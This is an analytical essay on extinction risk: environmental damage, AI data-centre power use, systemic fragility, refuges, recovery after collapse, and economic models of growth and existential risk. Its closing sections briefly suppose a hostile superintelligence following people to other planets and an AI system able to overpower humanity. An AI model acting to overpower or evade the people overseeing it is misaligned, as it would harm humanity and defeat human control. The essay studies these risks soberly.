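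Climate and ecological damage combine in the Amazon. Its trees draw water from the soil and release it into the air, and it falls again as rain further inland. Clearing trees weakens this cycle, and heat and drought then kill more of them. Sakschewski and colleagues report that researchers once proposed a threshold of 40% deforestation, but that warming within the range of the Paris Agreement lowers it to between 20 and 25%. A 2026 paper by Nico Wunderling and colleagues, listed in the Planetary Boundary Initiative's *pbi public newsletter 7th edition*, finds that deforestation in turn lowers the warming at which the forest begins to degrade, to below 2°C. The collapse of the forest would release a great deal of carbon and could ruin farming across much of South America, but there is no known way it could kill nearly everyone elsewhere.

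Some researchers also suspect that synthetic chemicals are reducing human fertility. The evidence is too weak to treat this as a threat of extinction.

### Joining the boundaries to catastrophic risk

Research on planetary boundaries describes damage to nature in detail but is vague about what would happen to people, while research on global catastrophes starts from harm to people and often gives little detail about the environment. Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh tried to combine the two in *Integrating the Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk Paradigms* (2014), which proposes a framework called Boundary Risk for Humanity and Nature. They treat human civilisation as a system that can recover from shocks up to some threshold. A larger shock pushes it into a different and lasting state, which they define as a global catastrophe. The risk is the probability of crossing this threshold.

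One can put the idea in symbols, though these are not theirs. Let *B* be the crossing of a threshold in nature and *H* the crossing of the threshold in human society. The risk that runs through nature is then

P(*B*) × P(*H* | *B*).

Planetary boundaries concern the first factor. A society with large food stores and working trade has a lower P(*H* | *B*) than a fragile one, even when the damage to nature is the same.

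Baum and Handoh use phosphorus as their example. Plants cannot grow without it, and farmers get most of theirs from mined rock. Excess phosphorus washes into rivers and seas, where it feeds algae that use up the oxygen. Use is now almost three times the boundary, but an abrupt return to the boundary could cut harvests and cause hunger unless farmers learned to waste far less. The framework helps identify such conflicts, but they give no probabilities to use in it. An estimate of the risk of omnicide would also need the chance that a collapse of society kills almost everyone. That chance is probably small for most environmental shocks, for the reasons that apply to nuclear famine.

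### The electricity that AI uses

AI adds to these pressures mainly through the data centres where companies train and run their systems. *Energy and AI* (2025), a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), estimated that all data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total. The research firm Gartner estimated 448 terawatt-hours for 2025, about 1.6%, and some other estimates are higher. The IEA's main projection for 2030 is 945 terawatt-hours, just under 3%, and Gartner's is 980. Forecasts become much less certain after that, and the IEA's scenarios for 2035 range from about 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours.

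Nobody knows exactly how much of this is due to AI, because data centres also handle email, video and banking, and few companies publish separate figures. Gartner attributed 93 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 21% of the total, to servers designed for AI. The Dutch researcher Alex de Vries-Gao used the production of specialised chips to estimate that AI systems could be drawing 23 gigawatts by the end of 2025, nearly half of all data-centre power. Drawing that much power constantly for a year would use about 200 terawatt-hours. The estimates differ partly because his is for the end of a year of rapid growth, while Gartner's covers the whole year.

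De Vries-Gao also put AI's emissions in 2025 at between 33 and 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Fossil fuels and cement emit about 38 billion tonnes a year, so AI's share was between 0.1 and 0.2%. Generating electricity for all data centres emitted about 180 million tonnes in 2024, and the IEA expects up to 500 million by 2035 in its fastest scenario. If data centres emitted 500 million tonnes every year for fifty years, the total would be 25 billion tonnes. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C of warming per thousand billion tonnes, so this would warm the world by about 0.01°C. The calculation leaves out emissions from making chips and buildings, but even ten times the emissions would add only about 0.1°C.

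The electricity AI uses today does not meaningfully raise the risk of omnicide, but data centres can strain local power and water supplies. In Ireland they use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, and some data centres draw on scarce local water. AI might also raise or lower emissions from the rest of the economy, which could matter far more than its own consumption.

### How much the damage adds to the risk

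On present evidence, environmental damage is unlikely to kill almost everyone by itself. The rate λ at which it causes disasters is high and rising, but 1 − *Q*, the share of those disasters that end in omnicide, appears to be extremely small. Ord's two figures add up to a risk of about one in 500 over a century, which includes permanent collapses that people survive. These figures are his personal judgements, but they are hard to improve on because there are no past cases from which to calculate the risk.

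Environmental damage may add more risk by worsening other dangers than it does directly. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30. If environmental strain raised that by a tenth, by provoking conflict or weakening governments, it would add one in 300, which is more than his combined figure for direct environmental risk. Nobody has measured the effect, and it could be much smaller than a tenth. Studies link drought and heat to some local conflicts, but that is weak evidence that environmental strain would make the release of an engineered disease more likely.

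Environmental damage also lasts a long time. A large part of the carbon dioxide people emit today will still be affecting the climate in thousands of years. If that raised the yearly risk of omnicide by one in a million, it would add about 0.01% to the total risk over a century, but about 1% over ten thousand years. People might remove the gas long before then if they still had the wealth and technology to do it.

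## Dependence on connected systems

The same drought can cause a famine in one country and only higher prices in another, depending on how much food each has stored and whom it can buy from. Growing human power could therefore raise the risk of omnicide without producing a stronger weapon, if it made societies more vulnerable to collapse. Billions of people now depend on food, fuel and medicine that come from far away, through systems that no single person fully understands.

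### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Researchers who study extinction have mostly concentrated on single events that could kill everyone directly, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid impact. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, thought this too narrow. They recommended a formula familiar from the study of natural disasters:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

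The hazard is the external source of harm, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is whatever makes a society easily damaged by the hazard, such as weak buildings. Exposure is the contact between the two, such as having those buildings in an earthquake zone. The hazard mostly affects λ, the rate at which disasters begin, while vulnerability and exposure mostly affect 1 − *Q*, the share of disasters that end in omnicide.

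Some vulnerabilities exist because people have failed to act, such as the lack of an asteroid defence programme, an example Liu and colleagues give. Governments keep others on purpose, as when an intelligence agency leaves a flaw in widely used software unfixed so that it can exploit the flaw later. Growth matters most for the vulnerabilities that arise as side effects, such as dependence on a few staple crops and on centralised electricity grids.

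Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system will fail, often because a small disruption spreads from one part to the next. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025), Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues think the world has become more vulnerable to such failures. Its parts are more closely connected. For example, the number of air passengers rose from two billion a year in 2000 to four billion in 2019. The parts are also less varied, since a few grains, companies and countries dominate food production. Most people now depend on industrial farming to survive, and the use of AI on farms could deepen that dependence.

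Connections also protect people. In a thought experiment that Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow, a hundred ladders lean against a wall and somebody ties them together. Each ladder is then much less likely to fall, but if any fall, they all do. Suppose that in a storm each loose ladder has a 5% chance of falling, and the tied set has a 1% chance. Tying them cuts the average number of fallen ladders from five to one, but raises the chance of losing all hundred from practically zero to 1%. Food trade works similarly. Imports make up for a local crop failure, so a bad harvest in one region seldom causes a famine there, but a failure of trade itself would hurt every region that relies on it.

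### The fragile world hypothesis

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim (2020) proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. This adds a fifth kind of vulnerable world to Bostrom's four. Beneficial and mixed inventions, the white and grey balls in his urn of inventions, can accumulate into a system that collapses even if nobody draws a black ball, a technology that is catastrophic by itself.

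The argument starts from a simple calculation. If a system needs every one of its *N* parts, and part *i* fails with probability *Fᵢ* independently of the others, the probability that the system fails is

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂) … (1 − *F*ₙ).

Manheim uses farms as an example. A traditional farm needed a family to run it, a blacksmith and some draft animals. If each had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the farm had a 3% chance of failing. Modern farms may need satellite positioning, chip factories, remote servers, skilled mechanics and bank credit. With a hundred needs at 1% each, the chance of failure would be 63%. Real farms fail far less often, because farmers keep reserves and can use substitutes. If each of the hundred needs had a backup that was just as reliable and failed independently, the chance would drop to 1%.

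So the hypothesis depends on backups disappearing or failing together, and Manheim gives examples of both. Farmers and firms discard old equipment, and the workers who knew how to use it leave. Carmakers bought metallic paint from several suppliers to protect themselves, but those suppliers all used pigment from one factory, which the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut down. Researchers later studied other firms in manufacturing, consumer goods and health care, and found that 12 to 13% of the firms' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further back.

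Firms have little reason to correct this on their own. A company can lose no more than its own existence, so it will spend less on safety than would be best for everyone who depends on it. Manheim compares the resulting fragility to pollution. He also thinks moderate spending on safety could make the eventual failure worse, because engineers can add several more layers of complexity between rare breakdowns before anyone discovers an underlying flaw.

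He says he would be proved wrong if new technologies favoured robustness over efficiency in every critical field, if wealth grew so abundant that backups cost almost nothing, or if engineers learned to find weaknesses before they caused harm. He concedes that computer networks are robust because their designers planned for failures. He supports his argument with examples and doesn't measure whether fragility has risen over time.

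Recent shocks are mixed evidence. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Manheim had warned of this kind of shared dependence, but nearly all the machines were running again within two weeks. When governments closed borders and workplaces in 2020, world output fell by about 3%, and most people still had food. Neither shock was nearly large enough to test whether civilisation could collapse, but they suggest that "almost certain" is too strong a description of where present trends lead.

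### From a blackout to a famine

A long power failure across a continent or more would test nearly every connected system at once. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible causes: a solar storm, a nuclear explosion high above the ground whose electromagnetic pulse damages electrical equipment, a coordinated cyberattack, or a pandemic so deadly that workers stay at home. Researchers dispute how much damage a solar storm would do, but if one wrecked hundreds of large transformers, manufacturers would need a year or more to replace them.

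Transport would soon begin to fail. Filling stations need electricity to pump fuel, and so do refineries and many railways. Hospitals and waterworks would switch to diesel generators and then run short of diesel. Shops in most cities hold only a few days' food, much of it refrigerated. The lorries that restock them would have no fuel, even though there might be plenty of grain in silos hundreds of kilometres away.

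Over the following months, some farms would be unable to run their irrigation, and others would be unable to order animal feed. Fertiliser factories would stand idle. Roughly half of humanity eats food grown with manufactured nitrogen fertiliser, so the next harvests would be much smaller even in good weather.

Public order is harder to predict. During a one-night blackout in New York in 1977, looting and arson were widespread, and police arrested more than 3,000 people. The blackout of 2003 cut off some 50 million people in the United States and Canada, including all of New York, but there was very little looting. Neither blackout lasted long enough for people to go hungry. If order broke down, repair crews might not be able to reach the power stations, and the blackout would last longer. Governments can also make a crisis worse. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that when food prices jump,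 countries often restrict trade, which usually pushes prices higher still.

Puerto Rico is a partial test of a long blackout. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, some residents waited almost a year for electricity, and researchers estimated nearly 3,000 extra deaths in the first few months, or about 0.1% of the population. Society did not collapse, but ships and aircraft were bringing food, fuel and engineers from outside. In a worldwide failure, there would be no unaffected region to send help.

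The world of about 1800, when farmers used almost no industrial products and fed around a billion people, gives a rough idea of the worst case. If industry disappeared everywhere and did not return, and farming could again support only a billion, more than seven billion people would die. That is 88% of today's population, close to the imprecise lower threshold for omnicide. Survivors would have better seeds than the farmers of 1800 and would know about germs, but they would have far fewer working animals and much less practical skill. The calculation also assumes that nobody could restart any industry for years, which is extreme because most factories would still be standing.

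### Three layers of defence

Even that disaster would leave about a billion people alive. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence that a threat must get past to end the species. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from growing to a global scale. Resilience keeps some people alive after a global catastrophe and able to continue the species. For a given threat over a given period, the probability of extinction is

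*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the probability that it causes a catastrophe, *g* the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. Halving any one of these halves *p*. If each layer fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, *p* is 1 in 1,000.

Failures are often not independent. The deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, happened after a bomb at another airport had diverted traffic there. The parked aircraft blocked the taxiway, so departing planes had to use the runway. Something similar could happen to the defences against extinction. Suppose the world is orderly 90% of the time and disordered 10% of the time, perhaps because of a war or a failure of infrastructure, and that every layer is much weaker when the world is in disorder:

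| State of the world | Share of the time | Chance that each layer fails | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly | 90% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Disordered | 10% | 55% | 16.6% |
| Overall | 100% | 10% | 1.7% |

Each layer still fails one time in ten overall, but the probability of extinction is now about 1 in 60, nearly 17 times as high. If all three layers always failed together, the probability would be 1 in 10. The formula for *p* still works, because *g* and *e* are conditional probabilities. Once prevention has failed, the world is probably in disorder, so *g* is about 33% and *e* about 52%. Using 10% for both would be a mistake. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not analysed how the layers affect one another.

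Connected systems could easily make prevention and response fail together. A government without electricity would struggle to secure its laboratories, track an epidemic or deliver vaccines. It is much less clear that resilience would fail too. To kill everyone directly, a threat has to be present everywhere, travel with the people it kills, or come from someone who hunts down survivors. A broken power grid meets none of these conditions, because it does little direct harm to people who never depended on it. If resilience failed one time in ten whatever the state of the world, *p* in the example would be about 1 in 300, which is three times the figure for independent failures but far below 1 in 60.

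### Refuges

A farm that needs a hundred inputs can fail if it loses any one of them, but humanity goes extinct only if every viable group dies out. More groups therefore make extinction less likely, provided that they don't all depend on the same things. Suppose a catastrophe gave each of 50 isolated communities a 90% chance of dying out. If their fates were independent, the chance that all of them died out would be about 0.5%. If there were also a 5% chance that the catastrophe would wipe out all of them together, the total risk would be at least 5%, however many communities there were.

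In the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa kept infected ships out and recorded no deaths from the disease. Neighbouring Western Samoa let one land and lost about a fifth of its people. Jehn and colleagues report a milder version of this pattern for Covid-19, in which the more democratic island nations controlled their borders more effectively and had fewer deaths.

Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents to find which places would cope best with a range of catastrophes, including nuclear war, large eruptions, grid failures and pandemics. No place was resilient to all of them. Australia did well against the widest range, and the features that helped most often were isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralised systems. Some of these features conflict. Isolation keeps out disease, but even Australia would need continued trade, because it imports most of its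 liquid fuel. The ranking is only illustrative, because the reviewers counted any factor that even one source linked to resilience, whether or not anyone had tested the link.

Emergency foods would also help, and Jehn and colleagues mention paper mills and breweries that could switch to making them. The larger industrial base that comes with growth is an advantage here only while it works. Converted factories need power and spare parts, so they would be more useful after a volcanic eruption that left industry intact than after a long blackout.

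Some researchers would go further and build refuges. Karim Jebari proposed underground shelters that are isolated, self-sufficient and always occupied. Nick Beckstead argued that they would add little protection, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some. His objection is convincing for dangers that pass within weeks. But submarines carry only a few months' food, and isolated peoples depend on their surroundings, so neither would protect much against a decade of failed harvests or an organism that spread through soil and water. Jebari's shelters would be most useful in those cases, if they could sustain themselves for that long.

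### Recovery after a collapse

Survival would not guarantee recovery. Survivors might lack easily reached fuel, as MacAskill worries, and Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that growing access to energy may have driven much of the industrial revolution. Metals would be easier to obtain than they were the first time, because survivors could take them from ruined cities. Libraries around the world would preserve more knowledge than any earlier society had, though much digital information would be out of reach without electricity. Governments and universities carried on after the Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans, but most of the survivors were farmers who could feed themselves. Whether an industrial society could recover from a similar loss is unknown.

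A collapse could also activate what Arnscheidt and colleagues call latent risk, a danger that stays dormant until circumstances change. For example, if governments were cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere and a collapse stopped the spraying, the warming that the particles had masked would arrive within years, when people were least able to adapt. Small groups of survivors would also be at risk because a population below a certain size tends to shrink until it dies out. That threshold may depend more on having enough people to cooperate than on genetic diversity. Hundreds of millions of survivors would be far above it, but the population of scattered, isolated settlements might be close to it.

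Judging by how long humanity has survived, people without modern technology faced a natural extinction risk of at most about 1 in 87,000 a year, by a cautious estimate. If a collapse returned humanity to those conditions for a thousand years, natural hazards would add at most about 1.1% to the chance of extinction over that time. Leftover weapons, engineered organisms and a damaged climate would add more, but nobody knows how much.

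Interdependence therefore mainly raises the risk of collapse. A lasting worldwide loss of industry might kill enough people to approach omnicide, but something else would have to kill the people who can live without industry. An engineered disease might do so, and it would be much harder to contain if the laboratories, transport and governments needed to fight it had already failed.

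## Whether growth also makes humanity safer

Growth funds vaccines, grain stores and asteroid surveys, so it can lower the hazard rate as well as raise it. Whether the protection outweighs the danger depends partly on how fast technology advances. The economist Philip Trammell and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner model this question in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). They find that the rate of technological growth that minimises cumulative risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Up to that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk. An earlier draft with the same title (2024) sets out the derivations. Both versions are about existential catastrophe rather than omnicide.

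### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the distinction between state risk, which comes from staying at a level of technology, and transition risk, which comes from developing a new one. Nuclear missiles on alert are a state risk, because every year they stay on alert adds another chance of war. The first atomic test in 1945 was a possible transition risk, and physicists checked beforehand whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If that danger had been real, it would have come from the test itself, no matter how long they waited to run it. According to *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, Bostrom called this second kind "step risk", and "transition risk" is Ord's term.

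Aschenbrenner posted the first version of the model online in 2019 as *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), and a commenter there compared the distinction between state risk and transition risk to walking or running through rain. State risk is like falling rain, in which a runner stays drier than a walker by spending less time in it. The simplest kind of transition risk is like raindrops hanging motionless in the air, because everyone who covers the same distance hits the same number of drops, whatever their speed.

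### How speed shortens exposure

Suppose that all risk is state risk and that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Cumulative risk is then

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*ₜ) d*t* = ∫ δ(*A*) (1/*Ȧ*) d*A*,

where *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology advances when it is at level *A*. The first integral adds up the risk year by year, and the second adds it up level by level. Doubling the speed at some level halves the time the world spends there, and so halves the risk it runs there.

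For example, suppose the world passes through three stages of 50 years each, with hazard rates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 0.1% a year, and then becomes completely safe. Cumulative risk is 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.35, and the chance of survival is e⁻⁰·³⁵, or about 70%. If each stage lasts 25 years instead, cumulative risk halves to 0.175 and the chance of survival rises to about 84%.

People living through the faster version would have good reason to think it more dangerous. They would reach the worst stage after 25 years, and by year 50 the chance of a catastrophe would be 14%, compared with 5% on the slower path. The chances would become equal only in year 75. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in conference slides on the model, therefore suggest that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology even when concern for the long term is not.

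The same reasoning counts against stopping. If the world stayed in the first stage forever, with a yearly risk of 0.1%, catastrophe would eventually be certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might drop a lot, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the past century again.

Stagnation does guarantee catastrophe eventually, but this implies very little about the next few centuries unless the present risk is high. In the example, stopping in the first stage is no more dangerous than the slow path until year 350. In the forum discussion under leopold's post, Trammell suggested a current hazard rate of 1% a century, for illustration, and guessed that most of it came from existing stockpiles and an unstable climate. Stopping growth might then lower it only to 0.8%. Even at a full 1%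 a century, it would take 3,500 years to accumulate a risk of 0.35. At Hellman's rate of nuclear war, if one war in a thousand kills everyone, it would take 35,000 years.

There may also be no safe stage. If the hazard rate never falls far or fast enough, *X* is infinite. A temporary acceleration can't change that, but a permanent one can sometimes make *X* finite.

### Why a richer world might buy more safety

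To explain why the hazard rate might fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government, or "planner", that can trade consumption for safety. Here *A* stands for the most that people could consume with the available technology, and *x* is the share they actually consume, so that consumption is *C* = *Ax*. The rest goes on safety, which includes anything people give up because the planner has banned a dangerous product. The hazard rate is

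δ = δ̄*A*^α *x*^β,

where δ̄ sets the overall scale. The exponent α determines how quickly risk grows with technology when *x* stays the same, and β determines how quickly risk falls as people give up consumption.

The model assumes that β is larger than α. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard rate if people spend all the gains on themselves. If they keep consumption at its old level instead, *x* halves, which divides the doubled hazard rate by four and leaves it at half its original level. A society can therefore become safer without consuming less. If β were no larger than α, consumption would have to fall towards zero for the risk to disappear, and no realistic policy could make the world safe.

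How much safety people will buy depends on another exponent, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Doubling everyone's consumption halves the value of one more unit if γ is 1, and cuts it by about 65% if γ is 1.5. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is greater than 1.

This is because a planner gives up consumption until the utility lost by sacrificing another 1% equals the value of the safety gained. That loss is proportional to *C*^(1−γ), and the benefit is proportional to the hazard rate multiplied by the value of the future. With γ above 1, the value of the future levels off while the loss keeps shrinking, so the hazard rate must fall exponentially, and its total over time is finite. With γ equal to 1, the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/*t*, so its total is infinite. With γ below 1, it settles at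 a constant level, and faster growth can make the expected date of the catastrophe earlier.

The result is an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which risk rises and then falls as a society grows richer. The economist Simon Kuznets thought inequality followed this pattern as a country develops, and others later proposed the same for pollution. A poor society takes up each dangerous technology because it badly needs the extra consumption, while a rich one benefits less from consuming more and has more to lose.

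Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with α = 1, β = 2, γ = 1.5 and growth of 2% a year, starting in 1949. They chose the scale so that the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today. In the simulation, the rate peaks around the middle of this century and then declines slowly, and humanity's chance of surviving forever from today is about 65%. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

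The decline requires people to sacrifice much of their consumption. With these values, *x* eventually falls by 1.2% a year, so a century after the peak people would be giving up around 70% of what they could consume. Ord estimated that the world spent about 100 million dollars in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a ten-thousandth of 1% of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reasonably call this a great underestimate of safety spending in their broader sense, since it omits the cost of regulation and of measures that people take for other reasons. But even in that broader sense, safety spending is still far below 70% of potential consumption.

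Many rich countries have much cleaner air than they had in 1970, largely because their governments regulated cars and power stations, but worldwide carbon dioxide emissions have kept rising. A country that cleans up its own smoke gets most of the benefit, while one that cuts its carbon emissions shares the benefit with the whole world. Reducing extinction risk is more like cutting carbon emissions, because most of the benefit goes to people in other countries.

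### When faster progress is more dangerous

The result about speed applies only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. Technologies may arrive earlier while the treaties, institutions and habits that make them safe develop no faster than before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve on a fixed schedule. Faster technological growth then turns a finite cumulative risk into an infinite one, which eliminates humanity's chance of surviving forever.

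To include transition risk, which rises with the speed of progress, they multiply the hazard rate by *Ȧ*^ζ, where *Ȧ* is that speed. When ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the time needed for the same progress, so the total risk doesn't change. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk, so the total doubles. That could happen if hurried researchers skipped tests, or if several new dangers at once overwhelmed the people trying to contain them.

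The three-stage example shows how much these assumptions matter. The slower path has the same chance of survival in every row, and only the reason for the danger differs.

| Source of the danger | Survival with 50-year stages | Survival with 25-year stages |
|---|---|---|
| All of it is state risk | 70% | 84% |
| The middle stage is transition risk, ζ = 1 | 70% | 74% |
| The middle stage is transition risk, ζ = 2 | 70% | 58% |
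| All of it is state risk, but protections still arrive in years 100 and 150 | 70% | 64% |

When both kinds of risk are present, some intermediate speed is safest. Suppose the slow path has a total state risk of *S* and a total transition risk of *R*, with ζ = 2 for all the transition risk. Moving *m* times as fast changes the cumulative risk to *S*/*m* + *Rm*, which is lowest when *m* = √(*S*/*R*). In the third row of the table, *S* is 0.10 and *R* is 0.25, so the best speed is about 63% of the original. Each stage would then last 79 years, and the chance of survival would be 73%. If *S* were 0.30 and *R* were 0.05, the best speed would be almost two and a half times the original.

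The 2025 version of the paper reaches the same general conclusion. In a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), by the business publication 2PM, it accepts that faster growth increases transition risk when that risk rises more than proportionally with speed, and that the safest growth rate may then be finite. That rate is still positive as long as there is any state risk. 2PM concludes from the paper that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions". The formula does not support this, since the best speed is below the present one whenever *R* is larger than *S*.

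Good policy can offset some of the danger of faster progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk if ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in their simulation. Faster progress brings more dangers into the same period, so a single safety effort can cover several of them. This is plausible for monitoring sewage for new diseases, which works equally well however many laboratories there are, but not for protective equipment, which every laboratory needs separately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this benefit and that they have not thoroughly studied transition risk.

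### The time of perils

On any of these assumptions, humanity can have a long future only if the yearly risk eventually becomes much lower. Carl Sagan called the dangerous period before then the "time of perils". In *Pale Blue Dot* he imagined that some civilisations limit what they do with their technology and survive, while others perish. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, thought that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries, and that its descendants could then spread through the galaxy. Ord dates the start of the period to the atomic test of 1945 and doubts that it can last more than a few centuries, because he argues that people will either bring the risk under control or succumb to it.

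Ord's argument is a reason to think that very high risk won't last, but not that it will end well. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued in the most detail that supporters have too little evidence for the hypothesis. He mainly disputes the belief that reducing extinction risk today has astronomical value because so many people could live in the future.

Suppose every century of human life has the same value *v*, and the risk of extinction is *r* in each century for ever. The expected value of all future centuries is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, the gain is the extra chance of survival, *fr*, multiplied by the value of reaching the end of the century, *v*/*r*. The *r* cancels, leaving a gain of *fv*. Removing all of this century's risk would add only the value of one century, however high the risk was. With a risk of 20% a century, humanity could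 expect only four more centuries on average, so if it escaped one catastrophe, another would probably destroy it within a few centuries.

Restoring the astronomical value requires assuming that the risk will soon become extremely low and stay there. A forum *Summary* of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* reports his view that there is limited evidence for such a strong assumption, and that nothing people do today is likely to keep the risk low for so long. For humanity to last a million centuries on average, the risk would have to be about one in a million per century. That is more than a hundred times lower than the lowest upper bound Snyder-Beattie and colleagues could put on natural risk alone.

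Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with Thorstad that people have mostly asserted the time of perils without a strong defence, and they intend the Kuznets curve to supply the missing evidence. Thorstad criticised an early version of their model, in which the risk came from the quantity of goods people produced. They replaced this with a risk that depends on technology, and believe the new version withstands his criticism.

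Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model only partly addresses Thorstad's objection. Economists have estimated γ from how people save and work, and values above 1 are common. Nobody has estimated α or β for threats to the species, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner picked the values in their simulation partly to make the curve easy to see. Their model therefore shows that the risk could fall under certain conditions, but Thorstad's objection still applies to anyone who claims it will. Some threats may also be impossible to defend against, however much money is spent. Settlements on other planets, the remedy Sagan and Parfit hoped for, would help against asteroids and epidemics, but a hostile superintelligence might be able to follow people there.

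### Rivalry among a few states and firms

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objects to treating policy as the choice of a single planner for the whole world. In a comment that another forum user quoted under leopold's post, he wrote that doing so was "assuming away approximately all of the problem". Such a planner would build no nuclear arsenals and would have invested enough after the SARS epidemic to stop Covid-19. Real governments build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and they may go on doing so however rich they become.

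Suppose the model's world consists of 25 equal countries, each of which cares only about its own citizens. A country that gives up some consumption for safety bears the whole loss but counts only one twenty-fifth of the benefit. Once all of them are spending on safety, the planner's rule makes the hazard rate at any given level of technology 25^(β/(β+γ−1)) times as high as under a single planner. With the simulation's values, that is 25⁰·⁸, or about 13 times. The countries would also start spending on safety roughly a century later. The hazard rate would still rise and then fall, but on a rough calculation the chance of survival would drop from 65% to a few per cent at most. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result, and they cite work in which Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments are far from the optimum now.

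If Shulman is right, the danger depends less on how large humanity has become than on how its most powerful organisations compete. Luke Kemp, who led the work on *Climate Endgame*, takes this view much further. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025) he traces the largest threats to a small number of states and companies that compete for power, status and profit. A handful of governments own the world's nuclear weapons, and a few companies build the most capable AI systems. Kemp argues that blaming "humanity" hides who makes the decisions, and that most people have contributed almost nothing to the danger.

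Critics of the term "Anthropocene", a proposed name for a geological age dominated by human activity, make a similar complaint. Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg argued in 2014 that the human species as a whole never chose fossil fuels. A small number of British factory owners installed the first steam engines, and early this century the richest 7% of people produced half of all carbon emissions.

Rivalry explains some things better than scale does, such as the fall in warhead numbers after the Cold War, which came while population and output were still growing. But rulers have competed for thousands of years, and none could threaten the species until growth in technical capability gave them the means in the twentieth century. In the model's terms, technology sets how high the hazard rate would be without restraint, and competition reduces the restraint. Rivalry also explains only some of the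 dangers. It has little to do with a lone attacker who wants to kill everyone, and a fatal laboratory mistake could happen even in a perfectly cooperative world.

If scale were the cause of the risk, the world might have to shrink its economy or population to become safer. If competition is the main cause, a treaty among a few governments could do more good than decades of slower growth. Without such a treaty, growth could make each rival more dangerous to the others.

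### What this implies for slowing AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for companies and governments to coordinate on the pace of AI progress. Others want a complete pause. *AI acceleration*, an early 2025 article in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work to suggest the opposite, that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. It argues that if making AI safe takes ten steps, taking them in five years rather than twenty means less time in danger.

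That follows only if each year spent at a given step is dangerous. If the danger comes from taking the step, the time between steps makes no difference, and rushing may make each step more dangerous. Creating the first AI system that could overpower humanity looks more like a transition than a state, although a world full of capable and poorly controlled systems would also have state risk. The result also concerns faster progress in every field at once, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. Slowing only frontier AI would let vaccine research and diplomacy continue, though it would also delay any help AI might give them.

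The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks a different question: how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for the sake of growth? In *The AI Dilemma* (2024) he considers a society that uses AI for *T* years and then stops. With AI, consumption grows at a rate *g* of 10% a year, but the risk of extinction, δ, is 1% a year. The society chooses *T* to maximise e^(−δ*T*)*u*(*c*), where *u*(*c*) is the value of life at the level of consumption it has reached. It should stop when

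*u*(*c*)/(*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/δ = 10.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, which Jones assumes starts at about 6. If γ is 1, this value rises by 0.1 each year and reaches 10 after 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33% over that time. If γ is 2, the society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

A high γ makes growth look safer in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, because it leads a rich society to buy safety. But it also makes further riches worth less, which weakens the economic case for gambling on AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a similar conclusion to Jones in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that a planner with realistic aversion to risk would pay a great deal to make AI less likely to cause extinction, and might prefer to do without the technology if the risk could not be eliminated.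 They also expect competition to push firms into handing more and more decisions to AI, even where each firm would rather keep some control.

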